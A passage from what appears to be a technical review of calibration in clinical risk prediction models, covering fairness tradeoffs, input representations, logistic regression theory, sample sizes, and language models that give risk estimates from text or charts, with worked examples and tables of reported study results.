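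Calibration within groups also conflicts with another idea of fairness, that a model should make mistakes equally often in each group. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of either 5% or 30%, both figures are correct in both groups, and doctors treat people whose risk is above 10%.

| | Patients at 30% | Patients at 5% | Events missed | Patients treated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 25 of 175 (14%) | 350 of 825 (42%) |
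| Group B | 100 | 900 | 45 of 75 (60%) | 70 of 925 (8%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups but misses 60% of events in group B and 14% in group A. Whenever event rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can be calibrated in both and also have equal error rates at every threshold.

For treatment decisions, calibration seems a better requirement than equal miss rates. Lowering group B's miss rate to group A's would mean treating many people in group B at a 5% risk while leaving people in group A untreated at the same risk. But a high miss rate can be a sign that the model lacks the information to identify high-risk people in that group, and better inputs could then reduce missed events without giving up calibration. Lett and colleagues also tried a different algorithm that directly reduced missed admissions, lowering the average miss rate across groups from 14.2% to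 12.5%.

### Evidence beyond calibration

Passing a calibration check shows that the recorded outcome happened about as often as predicted among patients like those tested, under the care they received. Whether using the model to guide treatment helps patients is a causal question that requires other evidence.

One option is to predict a patient's risk with and without treatment. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, did this for cardiovascular disease with the records of 4 million British patients. Simply adding a drug's effect, as measured in trials, to an ordinary model counts the benefit twice at the second visit. If the drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130, the model lowers the predicted risk once for the drug and again for the lower pressure. The team's final model makes an ordinary prediction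 at the first visit and then adjusts it for the causal effects of later changes. Its ICI was 0.001, compared with 0.005 for a version that relied on causal effects throughout.

That result supports only part of the model, because records show only what happened under the treatment each person received. Predictions for other treatments depend on assumptions, for example that two ways of lowering blood pressure by the same amount lower risk equally. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) argues that models that predict the benefit of treatment directly need their own calibration check. Randomised trials provide the best data for this, but van Geloven and colleagues note that these trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients.

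The most direct way to test whether a model does harm is to run a trial of it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to the model, then comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. This captures everything that affects the result, including doctors who ignore or misunderstand the predictions, but the result may differ in another hospital.

After deployment, hospitals can monitor who receives treatment and how patients fare, both overall and in important subgroups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators' guidance for focusing on predictive performance instead. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction gives weaker evidence than a trial, because other things change at the same time. But in the radiotherapy example, it would have shown that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours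 halved just after that group stopped receiving treatment.

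## Why might the way inputs are represented affect calibration?

A model's developers have to choose an input representation, the form in which data from a hospital record reach the model. Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease has a blood potassium of 7.0 mEq/L. The normal range ends at about 5, and a level of 7.0 can stop the heart. The table shows six forms that this result and diagnosis can take.

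| Representation | Potassium of 7.0 | Chronic kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Table of features | 7.0 in the potassium column | 1 in a yes-or-no column |
| Code counts | One more potassium test | One more record of the diagnosis |
| Code token plus bin token | "Potassium", then "top tenth" | "Chronic kidney disease" |
| Fused token | "Potassium in the top tenth" | "Chronic kidney disease" |
| Embedding | Part of a list of several hundred numbers | Part of the same list |
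| Sentence | "Potassium was 7.0 mEq/L" | "The patient has chronic kidney disease" |

The PREVENT equations use a table of features with one row per person. Intensive care models often use a row for each hour, which leaves many empty cells. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) fills each empty cell with the patient's nearest earlier or later result, or with the population median if the patient has none. Code counts are simpler and, in their most basic form, leave out the result itself, so a potassium of 4.0 and a potassium of 7.0 each add 1 to the count.

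Sequence models read a patient's history as a series of tokens, which are discrete units like the words in a sentence. Developers commonly sort each test's results into ten bins of equal size. They can then record each result as two tokens, one for the test and one for the bin, using the same bin tokens for all tests. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* that a high bin means high blood sugar after a glucose code and poor kidney function after a creatinine code, so the model has to learn what each pair means. A fused token represents the test and bin together, but fusing enlarges the vocabulary, from 19,364 tokens to 30,524 in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues.

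Binning loses information with or without fusion. Lee and colleagues note that potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 are likely to share a bin, although they carry different risks to the heart. The benchmark also includes "soft" bins, which blend two neighbouring bins according to where the value lies between their boundaries. But any value beyond the last boundary is assigned to the last bin, so 5.5 and 7.0 could still have the same representation.

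The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and combines these into one embedding for the patient. Guo and colleagues used the records of a Toronto children's hospital to train foundation models, which learn from broad data before being applied to a particular task. Each patient's embedding had 768 numbers, and a logistic regression with one coefficient per number turned it into a risk. This regression is the output layer. Much of what follows depends on whether a model has an output layer and which patients developers fitted it on.

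### Losing information without losing calibration

Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with a potassium result in the top bin, 800 have levels around 5.5 and a 5% risk of death, and 200 have levels around 7.0 and a 30% risk. A model that uses the exact values can give each group its own risk, but one that uses only the bin has to give all 1,000 patients the same risk. The correct figure would then be 10%, because 40 patients in the first group and 60 in the second would die.

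| | Exact values | Bin only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | 5% and 30% | 10% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Patients above a 20% threshold | 200 | 0 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 at that threshold | 25 | 0 |

Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated, but binning removes all of the model's discrimination within this group. At a 20% threshold, 200 high-risk patients therefore miss treatment.

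The same holds for any representation. Let X be everything in the record, f(X) the representation of it, and Y the outcome (1 or 0). Let the prediction S be the event rate among patients with the same representation, S = E[Y | f(X)]. Then

E[Y | S] = E[ E[Y | f(X)] | S ] = E[S | S] = S

The first step works because S depends only on f(X), so averaging outcomes within each group that shares a representation, and then across all groups that share a prediction, gives the same answer as averaging once over everyone with that prediction. The second step replaces the inner average with S, which is defined as that average. For example, if everyone with a predicted risk of 10% belongs to a group with an event rate of 10%, then 10% of them will have the event, however much information f leaves out.

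*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves a version of this for any division of patients into groups, and shows that subdividing the groups can only reduce the information lost. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) adds that a model can ignore part of its input and still be calibrated. So even a calibrated model may not use the exact potassium level it is given.

The cost of the lost information shows up in the Brier score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected score into three parts:

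Brier = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

C is the event rate among patients with the same prediction, and Q is the event rate among patients with the same full data. The first part is miscalibration, the second is information lost between the data and the prediction, and the third is uncertainty that remains even with the full data. For the bin-only model, the three parts are 0, 0.010 and 0.080. Recalibration can reduce only the first part, because it gives all patients with a prediction of 10% the same new prediction. The model needs a finer representation to separate patients with a 5% risk from those with a 30% risk.

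The proof concerns the true event rate for each value of f(X), but developers have to estimate that rate from a limited number of patients. A coarse representation can make this easier. With the 1,000 patients above, the standard error of the estimated risk is about 0.9 percentage points for the whole bin and 3.2 points for the 200 patients at highest risk. In a small data set, the model that uses less information may therefore be better calibrated.

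### Why logistic regression matches the event rate

Logistic regression has a further property that holds for every representation. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. The logarithm of that probability is

Σ [yᵢLᵢ − ln(1 + e^(Lᵢ))]

where Lᵢ is patient i's predicted log-odds. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. Since the derivative of ln(1 + e^L) is the predicted risk p, this gives one equation for each input j:

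Σ xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

Statisticians call these the score equations, and *Constructing targeted minimum loss/maximum likelihood estimators* (2025) notes that they have the same form in linear regression. The intercept is the coefficient of an input that equals 1 for everybody, so its equation is

Σ yᵢ = Σ pᵢ

The number of predicted events equals the number of observed events in the training data. This holds whether the other inputs are potassium levels, code counts, 768 embedding values or random numbers. Actuaries call this the balance property because it makes total premiums equal total claims. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, stresses that it comes from the fitting procedure and holds however the data arose. It generally fails if the model converts L into a probability with a formula other than the logistic one.

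Representation has a more direct effect through the remaining equations. If an input is 1 for patients with chronic kidney disease and 0 for others, its equation makes the predicted and observed numbers of events match among patients with the disease. If each potassium bin is a separate yes-or-no input, the numbers match within every bin. The choice of inputs therefore determines the groups in which the training predictions are right on average. An embedding does not guarantee this for patients with kidney disease unless some weighted sum of its numbers reproduces the diagnosis.

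Multiplying each equation by its coefficient and adding the results gives Σ Lᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0. This and the intercept's equation are exactly the conditions for a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so a standard logistic regression always has those values in its own development data.

Moderate calibration can still fail there, as in the blood-marker simulation described earlier. For example, both very low and very high potassium are dangerous. Suppose equal numbers of patients have low, normal and high levels, with risks of 10%, 2% and 20%. If potassium enters the regression as a single number (−1, 0 or 1), the fitted risks are about 6%, 10% and 16%, so the model estimates about five times the real risk for patients with normal potassium. If the three levels are separate inputs, the fitted risks are exactly right. Both versions contain the same information, so the miscalibration comes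 entirely from representing potassium in a form that doesn't suit the model.

### Penalties and training samples

With hundreds of inputs, developers usually penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression subtracts λΣbⱼ² from the log-likelihood, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score equation for each penalised coefficient becomes

Σ xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 2λbⱼ

If the intercept is exempt from the penalty, the total number of predicted events still matches the number observed. The totals within groups no longer match exactly, and the calibration slope in the training data rises above 1, because the penalty pulls predicted risks towards the average. If the software also penalises the intercept, it pulls the baseline risk towards 50%, and a model of a rare event will overestimate risk even in the training data.

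The penalty pulls predicted risks towards the average to offset the effects of overfitting in new patients, but developers may not choose the strength that does this best. Guo and colleagues tried five strengths for each task and kept the one with the highest AUROC. That suits their study, which compares discrimination, but AUROC does not measure whether predicted risks are too extreme. If a study chose penalties this way for two representations, the penalties alone could produce a difference in calibration.

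The mix of patients in the training sample matters even more. To test their models with few examples, Guo and colleagues trained output layers on samples with equal numbers of patients with and without the event, where they had enough events. The intercept's equation then makes the average predicted risk in those samples 50%. If the event rate in the hospital is 5%, the predicted odds will be about 19 times too high, and a patient with a real risk of 5% will get a prediction of about 50%. Such predictions need to be corrected before they can be read as risks.

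### Too many dimensions for the sample

The score equations apply only to the patients used to fit the model. Bai, Mei and colleagues proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) that unpenalised logistic regression gives risks that are too extreme in new patients, even if the logistic model is exactly right and there are many more patients than inputs. The error is roughly proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of patients, and it was visible in a simulation with 100 inputs and 2,000 patients. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, but they saw the same pattern in real data.

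*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) summarises work that found regression coefficients become seriously biased as the number of inputs approaches the number of patients. With enough inputs, the regression can separate the training patients perfectly, giving predicted risks of 100% to everyone who had the event and 0% to everyone else. Calibration is then perfect in the training data, but the predictions for new patients are far too confident.

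Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, discuss a widely used formula for the number of patients needed to reach an average calibration slope of S in new patients:

n = k / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here k is the number of coefficients and R² (the Cox-Snell version) measures how much the inputs improve the model's fit. With an R² of 0.1 and a target slope of 0.9, the formula gives a required sample size of about 85 patients per coefficient, or 1,700 patients for a table with 20 features and 65,000 for a 768-number embedding. These sample sizes are too small for models with high discrimination, and must be doubled at an AUROC of 0.9.

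The formula assumes no penalty, so it overstates what a penalised output layer needs. But penalties do not guarantee good calibration. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) examined ridge regression in small data sets and confirmed earlier findings that calibration slopes are close to 1 on average but vary widely between data sets. Chance also affects the slopes of small models without penalties. When Pavlou and colleagues simulated models with four predictors, using just enough patients for a typical slope of 0.9, only 54% of the models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

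### Codes that change meaning or disappear

The same token can correspond to a different risk at another hospital, even if a given potassium level is equally dangerous there. In the example above, the top bin had an event rate of 10% because a fifth of its patients had levels around 7.0. At a hospital with sicker patients, half the patients in that bin might have levels that high, and the event rate would be 17.5%, but the model would still predict 10%. A model that used exact values would stay calibrated, since the risks at 5.5 and 7.0 are the same at both hospitals. Recalculating the bins from the second hospital's data would not solve this, because "top tenth" would then refer to a different range of potassium levels.

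A hospital's codes can also be missing from the model's vocabulary. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for patients with a code for kidney disease and 2% for everyone else. A second hospital records kidney disease with a code the model doesn't recognize, so the model predicts 2% for all its patients. If a quarter of them have kidney disease, the real event rate is 4%, twice the prediction. Fitting a new output layer at the second hospital would restore calibration by raising every prediction to 4%, but the model still couldn't distinguish the patients with kidney disease.

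When Guo and colleagues applied their models to adult patients in Boston, the Toronto vocabulary did not cover 69.8% of the events in the Boston records. They fitted new output layers on Boston patients, which keeps the average predicted risk close to the observed rate. The missing events still lowered AUROC compared with models trained on the Boston records. A hospital that kept the original output layer could also get average predictions that are too high or too low.

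The same thing can happen within one hospital if developers train on finished records. Hospitals may add or change billing codes after a patient goes home, so a diagnosis in the training data may not be in the record when a doctor needs the prediction. Lee and colleagues left out billing codes for this reason. In the Boston data, potassium has one laboratory code for ordinary blood chemistry and another for blood gas tests, so a model has to learn that both measure the same thing. Developers can address this by translating local codes into a shared standard before training. When Lee and colleagues did this for intensive care patients, the vocabulary shrank from 17,752 tokens to 397.

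### Truncated histories and missing tests

Sequence models can process only a limited number of tokens at once. The limit was 4,096 in Lee and colleagues' models and 32,768 in Guo and colleagues'. The smaller limit was enough for the first day of over 99.95% of hospital stays. If a history is too long, the oldest events drop out, perhaps including the diagnosis of kidney disease. Separate code and bin tokens make a record roughly twice as long as fused tokens do, so about half as much history fits within the limit.

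Truncation is another way of losing information, so by the proof above it need not harm calibration if the output layer is fitted on histories cut in the same way. Calibration can suffer when the histories in use differ from those in training. For example, a hospital that has just changed its record system may have only a few months of data for each patient. The absence of a diagnosis is then much weaker evidence of good health than it was in the training data, and a model that gives it the same weight will underestimate risk.

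Missing tests are harder to deal with because doctors decide whom to test. Suppose a hospital measures potassium in 400 of 1,000 patients, mostly those who look ill, and all the results are normal. The tested patients have a 6% risk of death and the untested ones 2%. A sequence model can learn both figures, because only the tested patients have a potassium token. If the hospital then starts testing everyone on admission, the 600 healthier patients also get a token for normal potassium, and their predicted risk rises from 2% to 6%.

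A table that fills empty cells with the median would have avoided this error. It makes untested patients look like patients with normal results, so the model would predict 3.6% for everyone before and after the change, which would be right on average both times. The finer representation is less robust here, whereas the coarser one failed in the example with sicker patients. Whether a more detailed representation helps a model stay calibrated after a move or a change in practice therefore depends on what changes.

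### No output layer fitted to outcomes

A sentence preserves the exact potassium level, and a language model may have learned from medical texts that 7.0 is dangerous. But if someone asks the model for the patient's risk, no score equation ties its answers to the event rate. The same sentence could describe patients at one hospital where 2% die and at another where 10% do, and the model cannot adjust for the difference unless the prompt includes the rate. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* treats its language models' answers as categories rather than probabilities, and leaves calibration to future work.

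Developers can turn a sentence into an embedding and fit an output layer on local patients, just as they would with coded records. A study that compares a fitted model on a table with an unfitted language model on text changes both the input format and whether the model was fitted, so its results cannot show that the text caused a difference in calibration.

### What to expect from experiments

If this account is right, input representation should have little effect on calibration when developers fit a suitable output layer on many local patients and test the model on similar patients. With every representation, average predictions should be close to the event rate and calibration slopes should be close to 1. Discrimination can still differ substantially, because some representations lose more information than others.

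Calibration should differ more between representations when there are fewer training patients per input. Models that use high-dimensional representations and are fitted without a penalty should have calibration slopes below 1, and the slopes should move closer to 1 as the training set grows. With a penalty chosen to maximize discrimination, the slopes could be above or below 1.

Moving a model to another hospital without refitting its output layer should also produce larger differences, especially if many codes are missing there. Fitting a new output layer on enough local patients should remove most of the calibration error but not restore the lost discrimination. Language models that output a risk without any fitting should have the least predictable errors, which may change with the prompt's wording. This explanation would be doubtful if two ways of coding the same records repeatedly produced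 very different calibration slopes despite ample local data and well-chosen penalties.

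## Does calibration change when records are given to a language model as text or images?

Calibration can change a great deal with the input format if nobody has fitted the model to patients' outcomes. In one test, switching the same measurements from text to charts tripled a model's calibration error. Models fitted to outcomes usually have much smaller errors, and the few studies that allow a comparison after fitting show no consistent advantage for any format. The results depend heavily on how developers obtain a risk estimate from a model built to produce words.

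### Ways to get a risk from a language model

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask for a percentage, but the answers are coarse. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two open models how likely each of 3,228 intensive care patients was to die in hospital. Seven values made up 75% of the answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 87% of those from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. As a result, many patients had the same estimated risk.

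A second way uses the scores, called logits, that a language model calculates for every possible next token. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", then

risk = e^(ℓ_yes) / (e^(ℓ_yes) + e^(ℓ_no))

where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the logits of the two answers. The log-odds of this risk are simply ℓ_yes − ℓ_no. A model that leans towards "yes" whatever the question therefore adds a constant to every patient's log-odds, which makes all the risks too high without changing the ranking. Risks obtained this way are much finer. For the same patients, gpt-oss-120b produced 1,375 different values, compared with 55 when it stated percentages.

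This advantage disappears if the model reasons in words first. When gpt-oss-120b did so, it gave one of the two answers a probability of at least 99.98% for every patient. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended with a verdict (for example, that the patient would probably die), and the final token only repeated it. Developers can instead ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the risk estimate. But Jang and colleagues needed about 30 answers per patient before this method ranked patients better than a single stated percentage did.

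Developers can also fit an output layer to the model's embedding of the record instead of using its text output. This is the only one of these methods that always involves fitting to outcomes. The percentage a model states, or the probability it assigns to "yes", reflects local outcomes only if developers have trained the language model on them.

### Text and charts without training

In *ViSTA*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared text and images directly. They presented 11 measurements, such as heart rate and creatinine, from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care, either as a list of times and values or as 11 charts. They tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models that can read images. The predicted risk of dying in hospital was the probability of the token "1" rather than "0". Of the 1,000 test patients, 10.9% died. The table shows the ECE for each version. The last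 column gives a range because the team tried two designs.

| Model size (parameters) | Text, untrained | Charts, untrained | Charts with trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.567 | 0.496 | 0.033–0.034 |
| 4 billion | 0.130 | 0.386 | 0.037–0.038 |
| 9 billion | 0.450 | 0.726 | 0.028–0.067 |

All six untrained versions were worse calibrated than predicting zero risk for everyone, which would give an ECE of 0.109. The largest ECE, 0.726, is possible only if the average predicted risk was above 60%. The effect of format depended on the model, with text worse than charts for the smallest model and better for the other two. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Gao and colleagues suggest that a bias toward one answer token can produce such errors. This bias may well differ between a prompt full of numbers and one full of images.

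The same preference can make a model look well calibrated by luck. Acute kidney injury, the study's other outcome, occurred in 20.5% of patients. For this outcome, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.038 with charts, slightly lower than with either trained adapter (0.044 and 0.061). An ECE this low means its average prediction was within four percentage points of the event rate. However, its AUROC was only 0.63, compared with 0.74 after training.

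The adapter is a small network that reads the exact measurements and uses them to correct the model's representation of the charts. The team trained it on 5,000 patients per outcome and left the language model unchanged. The trained version therefore had two advantages over the untrained one, precise numbers and a fit to outcomes, and we cannot separate their effects using the table. The team also trained versions of the same models on text alone and on charts alone, which could separate these effects, but reported no calibration results for either. For kidney injury, these two versions ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs within 0.007 of each other at every model size.

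### Stated survival chances for cancer patients

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, also had trouble with calibration. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned cancer patients' data into short written descriptions and asked the model for each patient's chance of being alive at 21 points over ten years. For comparison, they trained random survival forests on the same data in table form.

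The study checked calibration with a test called D-calibration. If predictions are calibrated, a tenth of patients should die while their predicted chance of survival is still above 90%, another tenth while it is between 80% and 90%, and so on. GPT-5.6 Sol failed for all five cancers in both groups of patients, one from the public MSK-CHORD data set and the other from the Providence hospital network. The forests passed for all five cancers in the MSK-CHORD group, but only for pancreatic cancer in the Providence group.

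Like the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, this one is more likely to fail a model when there are more patients. The forests passed in all six comparisons with fewer than 1,600 test patients and failed in all four with more than 2,300. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with 622 patients, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain its results. Its main error was to underestimate survival at longer times.

The language model's estimates of survival time were often nearly as accurate as the forests'. For lung cancer patients in MSK-CHORD, for example, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the forests. MSK-CHORD measures survival from the day a laboratory sequenced the tumour, while the Providence data measure it from the first systemic treatment. The written descriptions omitted this starting point, which a fitted model learns automatically. The study's sample prompt asks only about survival from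 "now", so the language model had no way to allow for the difference.

### Correcting the risk without changing the text

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that reads a patient's record as structured text and answers a question about the patient with only a probability. They first used it "zero-shot", meaning without training it on the outcomes in question. They then fitted a two-parameter correction to local outcomes, which left the ranking of patients unchanged.

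| Outcome | Event rate | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.286 | 0.007 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.191 | 0.027 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.272 | 0.024 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.041 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.742 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

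The model ranked patients by their risk of death very well, about as well as a model trained on up to 1,000 local patients. But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of patients died. The ECE of 0.286 is exactly the difference between these two averages, so the model overestimated risk in every group of predictions. The original Qwen model, without the extra training that turned it into a probability model, was even more poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.426.

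On three sets of medical exam questions, MedJev's confidence in its answers was well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.028 and 0.063. This result may not carry over to patient records, because an exam question usually contains the information needed to judge the answer, while a patient's record does not reveal the hospital's death rate.

Lee, Sha and colleagues also report that 50 labelled patients were enough to reduce the ECE for death to about 0.03. But a sample of 50 would contain about one death, and predicting zero risk for everyone would do about as well, with an ECE of 0.026. With 200 patients, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064, depending on the outcome. It is also unclear how well the model would do at other hospitals, because the team adapted it using clinical notes from the same Boston hospital as the test patients.

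### Training the answer on outcomes

Jang and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the training. They trained a small Qwen model to write the evidence for each possible outcome, such as death and survival, and then answer without stating a verdict first. They used the probability of the answer token as the predicted risk. They tested this on five data sets, four for death in hospital and one for sepsis.

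After a first stage of training on example answers, the mean ECE across the data sets was 0.180. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and received a higher reward when it assigned clearly higher risks to patients who had the event than to patients who did not. Almost all the improvement from this stage was in calibration, as the mean ECE fell to 0.038 while the mean AUROC rose only from 0.868 to 0.873.

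Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement in calibration. The second stage also fitted the answer token directly to outcomes, using the same measure of error as logistic regression. The reward was based on the gap between patients with and without the event, which by itself gives the model no information about how common the event is. The first stage also used extra examples of patients who had the event, which tends to make predicted risks too high, as with the balanced samples described earlier. The second stage may therefore have been correcting a problem created by the first.

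The final figure looks better for some outcomes than for others. The ECE for sepsis was 0.039, but only 4.0% of patients in that data set developed sepsis, so predicting zero for everyone would have given about the same ECE. Training on outcomes also does not guarantee good calibration. Two other trained methods that use language models had mean errors of 0.219 and 0.285 in the same study.

### Text and codes after fitting

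The most detailed comparison of text and codes is *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026), from Imperial College London. The researchers replaced every code in a patient's record with its description in words, followed by any measured value and the time since the previous event. To build their system, tEHR, they trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, to predict the next token in these records, then fitted an output layer to each outcome while continuing to adjust the model. The comparison models read codes and were also fitted to outcomes. They include transformers, the kind of neural network that most language models use, and one of these, CLMBR-T, is a foundation model for hospital records. The table gives each model's calibration slope, with its Brier score in brackets.

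| Model and input | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tEHR, text | 0.90 (0.055) | 1.01 (0.091) | 0.85 (0.022) | 1.03 (0.131) |
| Transformer, codes | 0.66 (0.067) | 1.25 (0.102) | 1.07 (0.025) | 0.78 (0.146) |
| Same transformer, with code embeddings from a language model | 0.70 (0.060) | 0.70 (0.096) | 1.01 (0.023) | 0.84 (0.137) |
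| CLMBR-T, codes | 0.49 (0.063) | 0.57 (0.107) | 0.66 (0.024) | 0.74 (0.181) |
| XGBoost, code counts | 1.12 (0.061) | 1.32 (0.106) | 1.06 (0.024) | 1.16 (0.142) |

The text model's calibration slopes ranged from 0.85 to 1.03, and the other models' from 0.49 to 1.32. The text model's slope was closest to 1 for three of the four outcomes, but three other models had slopes closer to 1 for death in hospital. The text model also had both the lowest Brier score and the highest AUROC for every outcome. The Brier scores are weaker evidence about calibration because they also depend on discrimination, which AUROC measures.

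The models differ in much more than their input. XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees, received only counts of codes, without measured values or the order of events. CLMBR-T was trained on 2.57 million patients elsewhere, its vocabulary covered only 79.4% of the events in the new records, and it accepted only short histories. For readmission, CLMBR-T had an AUROC of 0.762, but its Brier score of 0.181 was worse than the 0.167 from predicting the event rate for everyone. Its calibration slope of 0.74 is unlikely to fully explain the poor Brier score, so its average predicted risk was probably wrong too.

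CLMBR-T's risks were too extreme for all four outcomes, while XGBoost's were too modest. Both models read codes, so the use of codes cannot explain why they erred in opposite directions. The two transformers in the second and third rows of the table have the same design and read the same codes, but one starts with embeddings that a language model made from the codes' descriptions. These embeddings moved the slope closer to 1 for three outcomes and further away for the fourth, where risks went from too modest to too extreme.

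The cleanest comparison in the study trains Mistral-7B in the same two stages with either a text description of each medical code or a new token in its place. With tokens, the AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772, so the descriptions clearly helped the model rank patients. But Gupta and colleagues give no calibration slope or Brier score for the token version.

### Notes and vital signs

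Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, fitted two models to predict death in hospital for the same patients, using different parts of their records from the first 48 hours in intensive care. One model, a transformer already trained on medical text, used the clinical notes. The other, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, used hour-by-hour values of 17 measurements, mostly vital signs. About 11% of the 2,448 test patients died. The third row of the table is derived from the reported slopes and intercepts.

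| | Notes | Vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.876 | 0.855 |
| Calibration slope (95% interval) | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.02) | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.97) |
| Real risk at a predicted 50% | 19% | 42% |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.075 |

The slopes are too close to tell apart, but the notes model greatly overestimated risk. It ranked patients better than the vital signs model, but its Brier score was slightly worse than the score of about 0.098 from predicting an 11% risk for everyone. After recalibration on separate patients, its Brier score fell to 0.072, while the vital signs model's stayed at 0.075.

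The transformer's overestimation is more likely to come from the model or its training than from the notes, because a simpler network trained on the same notes did not show the same problem. In a calibrated model, more than half of the patients with a predicted risk above 50% should die. The share who died was 56% for the simpler notes network, 60% for the vital signs model and only 37% for the transformer. The appendix seems to list these shares under the wrong column heading, but they fit the other figures it reports.

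### Format or missing fit?

A two-number correction removes a constant shift in log-odds equally well whether the shift comes from a bias towards answering "yes", the format of the prompt or an unbalanced training sample, so successful recalibration does not identify the cause of an error. MedJev's results do show that the text contained enough information to rank patients by risk of death, and that the model's main problem was the scale of its probabilities.

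Gao and colleagues' untrained models are the best evidence that format matters, because the measurements and the language model stayed the same. But which format did worse depended on the model's size, whereas one would expect the same format to do worse at every size if text or charts had a calibration problem of their own. This suggests that an untrained model's predicted risks are arbitrary, and that changing the format replaces one arbitrary error with another. The very large errors, above about 0.1, are therefore better explained by the models not having been fitted to outcomes.

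Format could still have a smaller effect after fitting. The studies closest to testing this have already trained the models needed: Mistral-7B with codes in place of words, and Qwen3.5 on text alone and on charts alone. Calibration slopes and intercepts for those models, with confidence intervals, would show whether format still matters once the fit to outcomes is the same.

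## Does a more complex model, or a different training method, change calibration?

Fitting a model to outcomes removes the largest errors described in the previous section, but the training method can still change calibration a great deal. When events are rare, developers often balance the numbers of patients with and without the event, which can turn a 5% risk into a prediction of 30%. A model's complexity has smaller and less predictable effects, which depend largely on how many patients in the training data had the event.

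### How chance patterns make risks too extreme

Suppose six of 200 patients (3%) have the event, and half of the 200 carry a genetic marker unrelated to it. In about one sample in five, at least five of the six events will fall in the same half by chance. If the split is five to one, a logistic regression using the marker predicts a risk of 5% for one half and 1% for the other, although every patient's true risk is 3%.

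A larger sample makes such a split very unlikely. With 3,000 patients and 90 events, each half will have 36 to 54 events in 19 out of 20 samples, so the predicted risks will usually stay between 2.4% and 3.6%. A higher event rate also helps. If 60 of the 200 patients have the event, the predictions will usually stay between 24% and 36%, around a real risk of 30%.

A more flexible model is more likely to fit patterns that are due to chance. With six events and 30 useless markers instead of one, about six of the markers will split the events five to one or more unevenly. A model that also uses pairs of markers adds 435 combinations, any of which may show a pattern that will not recur.

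Penalties counteract this by shrinking the coefficients. When the only input is a yes-or-no marker, Firth's penalty, a widely used version, amounts to adding half a patient to each of four counts: carriers with and without the event, and non-carriers with and without it. In the five-to-one sample, this lowers the ratio of carriers' odds to non-carriers' odds from 5.2 to 3.8. It also raises the average prediction from 3% to 3.5%, so a further step lowers the intercept to bring the average back to 3%. The final predictions are about 4.7% and 1.3%, which are less extreme than without the penalty but still too extreme. A stronger penalty would move them closer to 3%, but it would also shrink the effects of markers that do matter, which can make predictions too close to the average.

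Ensembles average the predictions of many models, which cancels out some of the chance patterns each model learned. Averaging can also push predictions too close to 50%. Suppose a patient's real risk is 2%, and two models err by the same amount in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, one predicting 0.5% and the other 7.6%. Their average is 4.1%. For a patient with a real risk of 98%, errors of the same size give an average of 95.9%.

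Boosted trees can be underconfident or overconfident. Their predictions start near the event rate and spread out as the algorithm adds trees, so predicted risks stay too close to that rate if training stops early and become too extreme if it stops late. The boosted trees that Gupta and colleagues tested on hospital records were underconfident for all four outcomes, but those in the Alzheimer's study described below were overconfident.

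### Foundation models against a penalised regression

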